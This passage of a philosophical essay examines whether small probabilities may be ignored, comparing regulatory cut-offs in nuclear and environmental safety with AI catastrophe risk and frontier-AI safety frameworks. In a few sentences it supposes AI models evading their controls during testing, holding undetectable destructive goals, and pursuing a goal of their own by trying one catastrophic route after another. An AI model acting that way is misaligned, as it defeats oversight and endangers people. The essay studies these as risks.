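The main argument for calling an AI catastrophe abnormal is that so much would have to go wrong. In the account by Cappelen and colleagues, humanity dies only if four safeguards fail. Degrees of abnormality add up along such a chain, since rearranging the conditional formula gives

ab(X and Y) = ab(Y) + ab(X given Y)

Two of the four failures seem quite ordinary: no scientific barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, and people don't ban the research. The answer depends mostly on the other two, that powerful AIs have destructive goals and that people can't reliably detect and disable them. If each of these adds 2 degrees, the catastrophe has degree 4, and someone with a threshold of 2 may ignore it whatever its probability. But if developers don't know how to give AIs safe goals or recognise dangerous AIs, neither failure needs special explanation,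 so the catastrophe has degree 0 and nobody may ignore it.

As the radon case shows, an average doesn't make an outcome abnormal, so the fact that earlier technologies haven't destroyed civilisation doesn't make an AI catastrophe abnormal. Thorough testing of a particular AI model could make a catastrophe caused by that model abnormal. Signs during testing that the model was evading its controls would have the opposite effect, as a tick bite does.

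Listing more scenarios, as Sotala does, can make a catastrophe more probable, but it makes the catastrophe more normal only if an added scenario is more normal than the others. If every scenario were highly abnormal, the whole catastrophe would be too. A single normal scenario prevents this, and Sotala's list may include one: companies and governments gradually handing over their functions to AI, which wouldn't require anything to malfunction.

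People who give AI catastrophe a 10% chance usually do so because they think some route to it is fairly normal, so they have little reason to ignore it on Smith's grounds. It is hard to use Smith's theory to resolve disagreements with them, because the theory requires ranking events by how much explanation they need but provides no test for settling disputes about the ranking.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes a related test that depends on models of how the world works. A person may ignore an event if the models on which it could happen together get only a tiny share of their confidence. They may therefore ignore the mugger's magic, but the test doesn't let them ignore snow in Los Angeles on a particular morning, which is very unlikely but fits everything we know about weather. They also may not ignore a home-made device that would destroy the world on one theory of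 physics and do nothing on another, if they are evenly torn between the two theories. Likewise, someone who gives a 10% chance to a theory on which AI would probably kill everyone can't use this test to ignore that outcome.

The word "together" keeps the total risk from being ignored only if the test is applied to the catastrophe as a whole. Suppose each of the 1,001 scenarios could happen on just one model, and each of these models has a 1-in-10,010 chance of being true. If that chance counts as tiny, each scenario is outlandish on its own, but the catastrophe as a whole is not. The verdict of Kaczmarek's test, like that of a probability threshold, can therefore depend on how the risk is divided.

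### Evidence that is too coarse

Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that some small probabilities can be ignored because of the kind of evidence behind them. It distinguishes chances that people know from numbers that express their ignorance. At a well-regulated casino, the chance of red at roulette is 18 in 38, or about 47%. A player at an unfamiliar casino might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair or that it always lands on black. The player's probability for red is then about 24%, although the wheel's actual chance of landing on red would be either 47% or zero.

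Most very small probabilities in practical decisions express ignorance in this way, and the evidence for them is often coarse. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, the evidence may show only that a project's chance of success is between 0 and 1 in 900 million. According to Rethink Priorities, a person who can't distinguish between the probabilities in such a range may sometimes act as if the true probability were zero.

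The threshold is then less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is. But people still have to decide how unsure they must be before they round down. Rethink Priorities also notes that if people always give some credence to a model on which the event is impossible, zero is always within the range, so rounding down would always be allowed. The argument doesn't apply to Bernoulli's game, since the players know the exact chance of every possible length.

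Evidence about a risk as a whole can be firm even when evidence about its parts is coarse. Rethink Priorities mentions a drive to the shops with a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident, which is the sum of the chances for every inch of the road. Accident records could support the figure for the drive even though nobody has evidence about any particular inch.

Suppose, similarly, that the government has good evidence that the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but knows only that each of the 1,001 exclusive scenarios has a probability between 0 and 1 in 1,000. Zero is a reasonable figure for any one scenario, but it can't be right for all of them, because the probabilities must add up to 10%. At least 100 scenarios must have a positive probability, so the government can set at most 901 to zero, and the rest must still add up to 10%.

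Rethink Priorities draws on Sarah Moss's theory, which requires this consistency within a single decision. On Moss's view, a person with imprecise evidence acts on one complete set of probabilities from those the evidence allows, and no allowed set gives every scenario a probability of zero. But the person may choose a different set for the next decision, even if the evidence hasn't changed. If someone offers the government 1,001 programmes one after another, each preventing a single scenario, the government can set that scenario's probability to zero each time and refuse them all.

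The evidence about the total risk from AI may be imprecise. Suppose it shows only that the risk is between 0 and 20%. The government's programme halves the risk at a cost of 1 unit, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk of losing 1,000 units saves 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit in expectation. Rounding the risk down to zero would mean refusing the programme even though nearly the whole range favours it. Rethink Priorities considers a similar case, in which people must decide whether to fire a missile at an asteroid without knowing the missile's exact chance of success, and finds that rounding down would be reckless. It argues that when underestimating a probability would do far more harm than overestimating it, people should act on a higher figure from the range.

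Rounding down is more reasonable when an action has tiny probabilities of both helping and harming. Rethink Priorities warns against counting the chance that a new technology will avert an AI apocalypse while ignoring the chance that it will hasten one. This concern applies more to Shivani, the donor who might give $10,000 to AI safety, than to the government. She may not have enough evidence to tell whether her gift would reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, increase it by the same amount, or have no effect. She could then round the effect of her gift to zero and still believe that the total risk is 10%.

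### Ruling out what one knows will not happen

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a simpler proposal called knowledge-based discounting. A person rules out everything they know will not happen, then maximises expected utility over the remaining possibilities. If Pascal knows that the mugger won't pay, he can keep his wallet however much the mugger promises.

Whether splitting the risk matters depends on how knowledge combines. Suppose that anyone who knows X won't happen and knows Y won't happen also knows that neither will. Then anyone who knows that each scenario on a complete list won't happen also knows that there will be no AI catastrophe. For someone who doesn't know this, splitting may allow part of the risk to be ignored but never all of it, as on Smith's theory. If knowledge doesn't combine in this way, and a high enough probability is enough for knowledge, the lottery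 paradox returns and a person could rule out all 1,001 scenarios.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone knows that their lottery ticket will lose. If nobody does, knowledge requires more than a high probability, and a critic can't claim to know that AI won't cause a catastrophe merely because the chance seems small. Someone whose evidence supports a 10% risk of catastrophe clearly doesn't know that AI won't cause one.

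Kosonen shows that the proposal can also make people pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose a player knows that ticket A, which wins only if all seven lottery numbers are right, will win nothing, but doesn't know this about ticket B, which pays a modest prize for five. The player holds B and will be able to exchange it for A if at least five numbers turn out to be right. The player would then make the exchange, because A might well win at that point. But the player now regards A as worthless, and so pays in advance to rule out the exchange, although they could keep B for free by refusing the exchange when it is offered.

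An AI company that knows its new model is safe might likewise pay in advance to ensure that a test couldn't stop the release, because if the test reported a fault, even falsely, the company would no longer know that the model is safe.

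## How do safety regulators stop a risk from being divided until it can be ignored?

Safety regulators routinely ignore risks they consider too small to need attention, which they call de minimis. Some of their rules deal directly with divided risks. According to a volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, interest in setting a cut-off for de minimis risks came partly from better chemical detection. Laboratories learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, where ten years earlier they would have found nothing, so regulators needed a way to decide which traces to ignore.

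According to *Why De Minimis?* (2007), a cut-off makes sense, if at all, only because policymakers have limited time and limited ability to process information. Fully rational policymakers would have no use for one. Regulators drop small risks to save work and hope that the answer will stay the same, whereas philosophers who want to resist Pascal's mugger drop them because counting them would change the answer.

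### Small risks that accumulate

According to Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, a regulator who applies a cut-off many times usually does good or at least no harm, but sometimes leaves people with a total risk far above the nominal cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator exempts any chemical that gives a person less than a 1-in-a-million chance of dying over a lifetime. If it exempts 20 chemicals a year for 50 years, and everyone is exposed to all of them, each person's total risk could be almost 1 in 1,000. Mumpower concludes that people should judge a cut-off by all the risks it lets through combined, even if each exemption looks reasonable.

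A lower cut-off limits the total risk only if the number of exempted risks is also limited. A regulator that wants a total risk of at most B, and expects to exempt at most N risks, can set the cut-off at B/N. For example, to keep the total risk from 1,000 chemicals to 1 in 100,000, it would set the cut-off at 1 in 100 million. But dividing risks into smaller ones can push the number of exemptions above N, and the total can then exceed B. To prevent this, the regulator has to limit the total itself.

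A risk can also be spread over its victims. Many cut-offs apply to one person's chance of dying, and a typical one is 1 in a million. In a country of 300 million people, a hazard that exposes everyone to that risk kills 300 on average. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not fall below such a cut-off merely by being spread over its victims, since each person's risk would equal the probability of the catastrophe, but a smaller catastrophe might. A 0.05% chance of ten million deaths, spread at random over eight billion people, gives each person a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million, which is below the cut-off even though the expected number of deaths is 5,000.

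### Rare accidents at nuclear reactors

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors use a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They start from events that could disturb a plant, such as a burst pipe, and trace the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could then damage the reactor core. They add up the yearly frequencies of these accident sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency. A large model contains so many combinations that analysts often leave out the rarest.

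Under *RG 1.200*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to these assessments, analysts have to choose a cut-off low enough that lowering it further barely changes the results. For example, an invented plant has 5 combinations that each have a frequency of 1 in a million per year, 200 at 1 in 100 million, 3,000 at 1 in 10 billion and 20,000 at 1 in a trillion.

| Cut-off per year | Combinations kept | Core damage frequency per year |
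|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 205 | 7 in a million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 3,205 | 7.3 in a million |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 23,205 | 7.32 in a million |

The first cut-off leaves out almost a third of the risk. The last step adds only about 0.3%, so the analysts could reasonably settle on a cut-off of 1 in 100 billion. They still have to judge how stable the estimate needs to be. *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment* (Cepin, 2005) proposed a method that sets stricter limits than the existing guidance.

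A government that used this test would not ignore its 1,001 AI scenarios. At a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 the scenarios contribute nothing, but at 1 in 100,000 they contribute the full 10%, and lowering the cut-off further does not change that.

The test can still give a false result. If the advisers divide the same 10% into a million equal scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The government could lower its cut-off from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and then to 1 in a million, find a total of zero every time, and conclude that the total was stable. This is less likely with a reactor model, because its combinations tend to have very different frequencies, so each lower cut-off includes a few more of them.

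The test would not have helped Bernoulli with his coin game either, because each lower cut-off would include more prizes and the total would keep growing. It works in nuclear safety because analysts add up the frequency of one kind of accident, and that frequency can't grow without limit as the prizes do.

Even when the total is stable, the analysis can misjudge individual safety features. Analysts can measure a component's importance by assuming it has failed and calculating how many times larger the plant's risk becomes. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, warned in guidance it has since replaced that too high a cut-off removes some components from the list of combinations of failures. Those components then get an importance of exactly 1, as if their failure would not change the risk.

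Suppose 1,000 of the rarest combinations in the table involve a backup pump that fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Together they add only 1 in a billion to the yearly risk, so leaving them out hardly affects the total. But if the pump is out of service, they add 1 in 100,000, which more than doubles the plant's risk. The IAEA's remedy is to rerun the whole model with the component failed, or at least to use a list with a lower cut-off. An AI company could make the same mistake if it removed a safeguard because it protected only against scenarios the company had already dropped.

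The US guide also covers division by location. Fire analysts divide a plant into compartments and may drop those that look unimportant, but they have to include the dropped ones again when they consider fires that spread between compartments.

A fixed cut-off can become too high as plants get safer. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, at the reactor maker Westinghouse, explain that risk assessments for older plants typically left out external hazards that contributed less than 1 in a million per year to core damage. At newer plants, the risk from internal causes is typically at least ten times lower than at older ones. If the rest of a new plant's risk is 3 in 10 million per year, an external hazard of 9 in 10 million would be three times as large and still fall below the old cut-off. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the cut-off may need adjusting for designs with a much lower risk.

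### Events defined too narrowly

The planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, has to contain its waste for thousands of years. *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the US Department of Energy to leave out of its safety assessment any event with less than a 1-in-100-million chance of happening per year. For groundwater protection, the cut-off is a thousand times higher, so an event that has to be considered in the safety assessment can be left out of the groundwater assessment.

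An earlier version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limits on performance assessments* set the main cut-off at the same rate, stated as 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Because the period is stated, nobody can get around the limit by measuring the risk per day. But a hazard just below the limit would have almost a 1% chance of happening over a million years.

The rate doesn't prevent anyone from dividing the event. Suppose magma has a 1-in-10-million chance per year of breaking into the repository. The Department could define eleven equally likely events according to where the magma enters, and each would fall below the limit.

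The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan*, its 2003 guidance for staff, requires reviewers to check whether the Department of Energy defined an excluded event too narrowly. For every class of scenarios that the Department dropped, reviewers also look at related classes to see whether a narrow definition led to the exclusion. The remaining classes must not overlap and must include every event that the Department hasn't validly excluded.

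The plan gives no formula for what counts as "too narrowly". Reviewers can't solve the problem by merging everything, because a wide enough category would hide differences that matter to the assessment. They also have to confirm that the Department estimated separate probabilities for magma that stays underground and magma that reaches the surface. The protection therefore depends on reviewers who understand the geology and have no stake in the answer.

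Two of their other checks matter for AI. When an event's probability is uncertain, the Department must compare the mean of the range with the limit. For example, experts might give a 90% chance that an event's rate is 1 in a billion per year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 5 million. The mean is about 2 in 100 million, so the event stays in the assessment even though its rate is probably far below the limit. This is stricter than rounding an uncertain probability down to zero. Reviewers must also verify that the Department counted the damage from repeated small earthquakes as well as rare large ones. The damage from repeated small earthquakes is analogous to an AI catastrophe that builds up from lesser harms.

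A second exemption in the regulations is easier to abuse. The Department may leave out events above the cut-off if including them wouldn't significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. If the Department tested one event at a time, this exemption would have the same weakness as a bare threshold. Leaving out any one of the government's 1,001 AI scenarios changes the total by a thousandth, but leaving them all out removes the whole risk. The reactor test avoids this because analysts compare totals that leave out everything below the cut-off at once.

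### Actions broken into parts

Environmental regulators have had to deal with people who divide a project into parts. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US government agencies to study how their actions affect the environment, but it requires the most thorough study only for actions with significant effects. An agency could try to avoid that study by presenting one long road as ten short ones.

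The US Council on Environmental Quality, part of the president's office, addressed this problem in rules first issued in 1978. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), an agency couldn't avoid finding an action significant by calling it temporary or by "breaking it down into small component parts". Agencies also had to consider whether an action was related to others whose effects were insignificant individually but significant together. While the first provision covers one builder who divides a road into ten projects, the second could cover ten builders who each build a short road. That is closer to the problem of many AI companies each adding a little risk.

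Neither provision is still in force. Following an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of the Council's rules under the Act, effective 11 April 2025. The Council had also concluded that it might lack authority to bind other agencies, because the executive order it relied on in 1978 was no longer in force. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Act remains law, and agencies have their own procedures, but these are changing too. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that in February the Department of the Interior removed its requirement to analyse cumulative effects.

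Pesticide regulation has a firmer basis, because a statute requires regulators to add exposures together. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency has to combine a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home, and has to consider the joint effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. If a person takes in 60% of the safe dose of each of two equally potent pesticides that act on the same nerve enzyme, each exposure looks acceptable by itself, but together they exceed the limit.

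A shared mechanism gives regulators a reason to group some chemicals and not others, but they can't simply copy this approach for AI. Two doses of similar poisons add up inside one body, whereas two AI models with the same hidden flaw may be dangerous or safe together. Regulators can use a shared mechanism to decide which risks to examine together, but they still have to work out how those risks combine.

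### What AI rules assess

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, but not AI systems, the products that companies build from models. So each assessment covers one kind of risk, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control, from one model.

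According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI companies define tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do, and choose for themselves which tier they will accept. They are supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Defining the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a launch, but the total risk can still be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own.

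The Code partly addresses this by also requiring companies to judge whether a model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. But it gives no method for adding up the parts, and there is no obvious way to add tiers of capability as one would add probabilities. It also sets no limit on the combined risk from all of one company's models, or from all companies.

The Code is also vague about the period over which a risk is accepted. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have to review their safety framework at least every 12 months and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market. These deadlines only set when companies must check, and a tier of capability doesn't determine whether the accepted risk is for a year or for as long as anyone uses the model.

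On the other hand, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires more than a low risk estimate before a company can use simpler measures. Signatories accept that they will often need to use the most advanced measures available, unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This standard resembles knowledge-based discounting, and both are harder to exploit by dividing a risk than a probability threshold is.

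Developers' own frameworks used similar units in 2024 and 2025. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set separate capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but didn't require an estimate of the total risk across the three. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also used capability thresholds, but it guarded against dividing progress into small steps. The company had to compare each new model with the last one it had assessed in full. An improvement equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or six months of accumulated refinements, required a new full assessment. Four successive improvements of 50% multiply to a factor of about 5, so the fourth would trigger an assessment even though each one is well short of fourfold.

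*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on capability from limits on risk itself, which combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It recommends using risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, because estimates of risk aren't yet reliable enough to base decisions on directly. A regulator can add up numerical limits, but if the limit applies to each model, the total risk allowed still grows with the number of models.

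### What the same methods would need for AI

A limit on total risk would remove the incentive to divide a risk. Suppose that governments allowed the whole AI industry a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and shared it equally among 20 companies. Each company would have an allowance of 1 in 20,000. If it released ten models a year, and each could cause a catastrophe in four mutually exclusive ways, it could allow an average of 1 in 800,000 for each way in each model. Dividing the four ways into forty would not help the company, because its total allowance would stay the same.

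If a company split into ten firms and each claimed a full share, the group would have ten times the company's old risk allowance, so the regulator would have to count firms under common control as one. The regulator would also have to take back part of every existing company's share whenever a new company entered the market.

Measuring the risk is the harder problem. Reactor analysts estimate how often pumps and valves fail from the operating records of their own and other plants. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can yet tell a risk of 1 in 200,000 per model from one of 1 in 2,000. Until someone can, a budget set in probabilities would mostly reward companies with optimistic estimates. A regulator might do better to limit things it can count, such as the number of highly capable models that companies release without certain safeguards.

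The convergence test also needs a good model, because a stable total shows only that the analysts have counted nearly everything in their model. The IAEA describes risks missing from the model as the most difficult kind of uncertainty to deal with, and lists of AI scenarios are surely less complete than lists of pipes and valves.

An independent estimate of the whole risk would help. If the government believes the total is 10% but the scenarios it has kept add up to 1%, it should enter the missing 9% as "other catastrophes" and keep that entry above the cut-off. The estimate would also show that the stable result from the million equal scenarios is wrong, because their total is zero rather than 10%. However, the independent estimate may itself be wrong, and there is no operating history to correct it.

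Low probabilities are also less reliable when someone may cause an accident deliberately. The US reactor guide excludes sabotage, and the IAEA suggested that plants preparing for malicious acts should reconsider severe events they had dropped as too rare. An accident that needs three valves to fail at once is improbable, but a saboteur can close all three. Similarly, a person, or an AI pursuing a goal of its own, might look for a way to cause an AI catastrophe. If it can try one route after another, the low probabilities of the separate routes are a poor guide to the chance that it will find one that works. Analysts would have to estimate the chance that someone tries, and then the chance that at least one route is open.

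An anti-splitting rule requires less arithmetic, but it has to define what counts as a single whole. For gradual improvements, one workable definition is all the changes since the last fully assessed model, which Anthropic used as its point of comparison. For releases, a regulator could treat all versions of the same underlying model, and the products that companies build from it, as one action. As at Yucca Mountain, someone other than the applicant would have to check that the definitions weren't too narrow, and would need to see the scenarios the company dropped as well as those it kept.

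A rule of this kind for one company would still leave out the risk that many companies create together. To apply something like the old environmental test of cumulative effects, a regulator needs to know what the other companies are releasing, which a single developer can't learn from its own assessment. The EU's AI Office is in a better position to know, because every company that signs the Code has to send it a report on each model. It could start by asking companies to state the risks in those reports in a form that it can add up.

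## Does partition dependence discredit the ignoring of small probabilities?

The reviewers at Yucca Mountain know the geology, so they can judge whether someone has defined an event too narrowly. A philosopher who presents a threshold as a principle of rational choice has to explain what such a reviewer should look for, and critics of discounting doubt that anyone can.

### The case against

The main objections fit into one argument:

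1. A rational verdict doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the possibilities.
2. If people ignore every outcome or state below a threshold, their verdicts do depend on how they divide the possibilities.
3. Every known way of removing this dependence either chooses a division arbitrarily or breaks another principle of rational choice.
4. Therefore, it is not rational to ignore small probabilities.

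Gustafsson (2022) defends premise 1 in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, arguing that a ranking of options is arbitrary if it depends on an arbitrary division of states. Barrington defends premise 2, calling partition problems a "relatively deep feature" of discounting because one can always split a probable state into enough improbable ones. Isaacs's objection about repeated choices supports the same premise, using separate decisions instead of separate scenarios. Kosonen supplies most of the evidence for premise 3 by working out which principles each version of discounting violates.

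Some of those principles look easy to restore. Barrington considers adding a rule that people always choose an option that dominates the others, a patch discussed by Monton and by Alan Hájek, another critic of discounting. Suppose a surgeon has to choose between two brain implants for depression, each equally likely to be the one that works, depending on the patient's genes. There is also a 0.2% chance that either implant would paralyse the patient, but in that case the second would still cure her depression. The second implant is clearly the better choice, yet a surgeon who ignores the 0.2% is indifferent. The dominance rule doesn't help, because the first implant is better for a patient whose genes suit it.

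Ordinary expected utility would break this tie correctly, as it does in tail discounting. But if the first implant were one cent cheaper, there would be no tie, and the surgeon would choose that implant. Barrington finds this kind of insensitivity, which arises however one divides the possibilities, more troubling than partition dependence.

The argument has two gaps. Premise 2 isn't true of tail discounting, which gives the same verdict however finely someone divides equally good outcomes, so the case against tail discounting has to rest on the other principles it breaks, such as Independence. Premise 3 covers only the known repairs. Kosonen concludes more cautiously that every version so far has significant problems and that it remains to be seen whether a better one exists.

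### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, tries to rule out better versions in advance. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Some prospects contain only improbable outcomes, and it would be wrong to ignore any of them.
2. A discounter therefore needs a procedure for telling these prospects apart from cases like Pascal's mugging, where ignoring an improbable outcome seems right.
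3. Any precise procedure either produces fanatical verdicts, as bad as those of orthodox decision theory, or makes preferences go round in a circle.

Cibinel adds that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help, because it leads to one of the same two results.

Tail discounting produces the fanatical verdicts. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) illustrates this with a donor who can save 1,000 lives through a malaria charity or fund research with a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but a tail discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores its chance of success and gives to the charity. If there is also a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will come about whatever the donor does, that outcome is no longer extreme, as with Pascal's hope of Heaven. The donor then counts the tiny chance and funds the research, although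 its chance of success has not changed.

Barrett, who defends discounting, still finds this less objectionable than fanaticism, because a tail discounter can ignore a small chance of a very good result when nothing else is likely to bring about an equally good one. The same feature means that small additions to a large AI risk matter. A rule that treats gains and losses alike can't count every small contribution to a likely catastrophe while ignoring every small contribution to a fairly likely utopia.

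The baseline version of tail discounting, which Barrett calls difference-making discounting, avoids the fanatical verdict by ranking only the differences the donor makes. It runs into the circle instead. Barrett shows this with three prospects and a threshold of 0.05:

| | 90% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

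Someone starts with Cold and can trade:

- Compared with Cold, Medium has a 5% chance of being far worse and otherwise pays $50 more. The discounter cuts off the loss and trades.
- Medium is now the baseline. Compared with it, Hot also has a 5% chance of being far worse and otherwise pays $50 more, so the discounter trades again.
- Hot is now the baseline. Compared with it, Cold has a 10% chance of paying $999,900 more and otherwise pays $100 less. The cut removes only half of that 10%, so the discounter values the change at about $55,000 and trades back.

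If each trade costs a dollar, the discounter ends up with Cold again, three dollars poorer. A fixed baseline would prevent this cycle, but here the baseline changes with every trade.

A moving baseline is another way to divide an AI risk. Suppose a company has 1,111 safeguards, each of which prevents a different, mutually exclusive 9-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, and that dropping a safeguard saves 0.01 units. If the company always compares the next step with its current practice, it drops all of them one by one. The risk has now risen by about 10 percentage points, and the company would value restoring all the safeguards at about 89 units. Using the last fully assessed model as the baseline, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, limits this drift, but the date of that assessment determines which steps the company adds together.

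According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an online account of a paper by Tarsney, quantile discounting also makes preferences circular, so Tarsney remains sceptical of it despite finding it the most plausible version of discounting.

Cibinel concludes that unless someone finds a general framework for discounting, people must either accept the problems with fanaticism or question whether any theory of how to decide is possible. The dilemma is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a perfect discounting rule exists, but it doesn't show that Pascal ought to pay the mugger.

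### Personal thresholds and permissions

Monton admits that the theory is unfinished. Kosonen quotes Monton as having no "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you just yet (sorry)". This is reasonable, since one can show that a theory is wrong without having a replacement. But it means that Monton's examples of people who maximise expected utility and end up dead or poor are only evidence against expected utility, not yet for a threshold.

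Monton also lets people set their own threshold, within reason, which answers the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary. Barrett answers it by making the threshold vague, and calls Condorcet's exact figure of 1 in 144,768 ridiculous. Neither answer stops the verdict from depending on how the risk is divided. Two people with different thresholds disagree about how much risk is worth their attention, which may be no stranger than disagreeing about how much to spend on insurance. But a government is inconsistent if it buys a safety programme under one description of a 10% risk and rejects it under another. A vague threshold doesn't prevent this, because the government's advisers can keep dividing the catastrophe until every scenario is clearly negligible.

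Nicholas Smith, who defended discounting in 2014, says only that people may ignore small probabilities, not that they must. This weakens the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the government still has to buy the programme if it treats the catastrophe as one outcome, but may refuse if it lists 1,001 scenarios. A better answer is Smith's suggestion that the threshold might not apply to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The government would then have to count all 1,001 scenarios. But the mugger's offer also has finitely many outcomes, so Pascal would have to count the chance that the mugger keeps his promise.

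### Every theory has a cost

Barrett's broader defence is that one should compare theories rather than reject each one for its faults. A trilemma from Beckstead and Thomas supports this approach. They show that every theory of how good prospects are has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- It is reckless, which is their word for fanatical.
- It is timid if, for some good and some probability of getting it, no prize, however great, can make up for a slightly lower probability.
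- It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

To prove this, suppose a theory isn't timid. Starting from a sure good, we can repeatedly lower the probability slightly and increase the prize enough that each prospect is better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, however small the probability of the prize has become, so the theory is reckless. The devil's 50,000 trades are a series of this kind. Anyone who wants to avoid the final result has to refuse a trade that looks attractive or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

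Discounting is timid around its threshold, but Barrett argues that this seems less strange if the threshold is vague. Adding a single grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, yet heaps exist. Similarly, no slight reduction ever seems to turn a probability that matters into a negligible one. This plausibly explains why every trade the devil offers looks acceptable.

The trilemma means that a critic can't refute discounting just by pointing out that it is timid, since the alternatives are reckless or non-transitive. But it doesn't excuse partition dependence, because a theory can be timid without depending on how the possibilities are divided. Expected utility theory with an upper limit on utility is timid and partition-invariant, and so is tail discounting when the pieces are equally good. Partition dependence is therefore a decisive objection to naive discounting, which is also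 timid and has little advantage over these rivals except simplicity. Barrett defends discounting but gives up on ignoring improbable outcomes for this reason.

The same comparison supports the case for tail discounting. Tail discounting violates other principles, but anyone who allows unlimited value has to give up some principle. Barrett describes a result by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell about two games, Leftie and Rightie, that use the same spinner. If it lands on the left, Leftie gives 2 lives and Rightie gives the prize of a coin game: 4 lives with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on. If it lands on the right, the games swap prizes. Both games offer the same chance of every prize, so they should be equally good.

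Now add the payout of Leftie to each. According to a principle called separability, adding the same thing to both options shouldn't change how they compare. But the totals, in lives, are:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftie + Leftie | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Rightie + Leftie | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

The second total is better by 2 lives at every probability, so stochastic dominance requires preferring it. No theory can satisfy both principles if value has no limit.

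Expected utility maximisers have a partial answer, since they satisfy both principles when every prospect has finitely many outcomes. Tail discounters break separability even then. Barrett replies that separability is attractive because distant events we can't affect seem irrelevant to our choices, and that nobody can be certain that distant aliens never played a game with infinitely many possible prizes. This reduces the advantage of expected utility, but tail discounters still break separability in simpler and more familiar cases.

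### When nobody knows the probabilities

Gustafsson's paper concerns choices in which people have no probabilities for the relevant states. A traditional method for such choices is the Laplace rule, which assigns every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Suppose option A is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option B is worth 1 in the first and 7 in the second. With two states, A has an expected utility of 5 and B has 4. If someone splits the second state in two, each of the three states gets a probability of 1/3, so A's expected utility falls to 4, B's rises to 5, and the ranking reverses.

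Many people reject the Laplace rule because of this, but Gustafsson proves that its plausible rivals have the same weakness. The proof uses three new options, where states 2a and 2b are parts of a single state 2:

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before anyone splits state 2, X is worth 2 and 1 while Y is worth 1 and 2. Neither state seems more probable, so X and Y are equally good.
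2. If splitting a state makes no difference, X and Y are still equally good in the table.
3. Y and Z differ only in that their values in states 1 and 2b have changed places. These states don't differ in apparent probability either, so Y and Z are equally good.
4. If adding another option doesn't affect how two options compare, both results hold when all three are available. By transitivity, X and Z are then equally good.
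5. But Z is better than X in state 2a and the same in the others, so Z must be better.

The conditions can't all hold, and Gustafsson finds the condition that splitting a state makes no difference less plausible than the others. Premise 1 of the argument against discounting therefore can't be a requirement of every rational choice. People who know nothing about the probabilities may have to let their verdict depend on how the states are divided, even though they have no good reason to divide them that way.

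This only partly excuses the discounter. When the government splits a 10% catastrophe into 1,001 equally likely scenarios, it knows that each has a probability of 1 in 10,010 and that together they make 10%. That is enough to reach the same verdict as before, but a naive discounter discards this information. Under the Laplace rule, by contrast, splitting a state changes the total probability of its parts because nobody knew the total to begin with.

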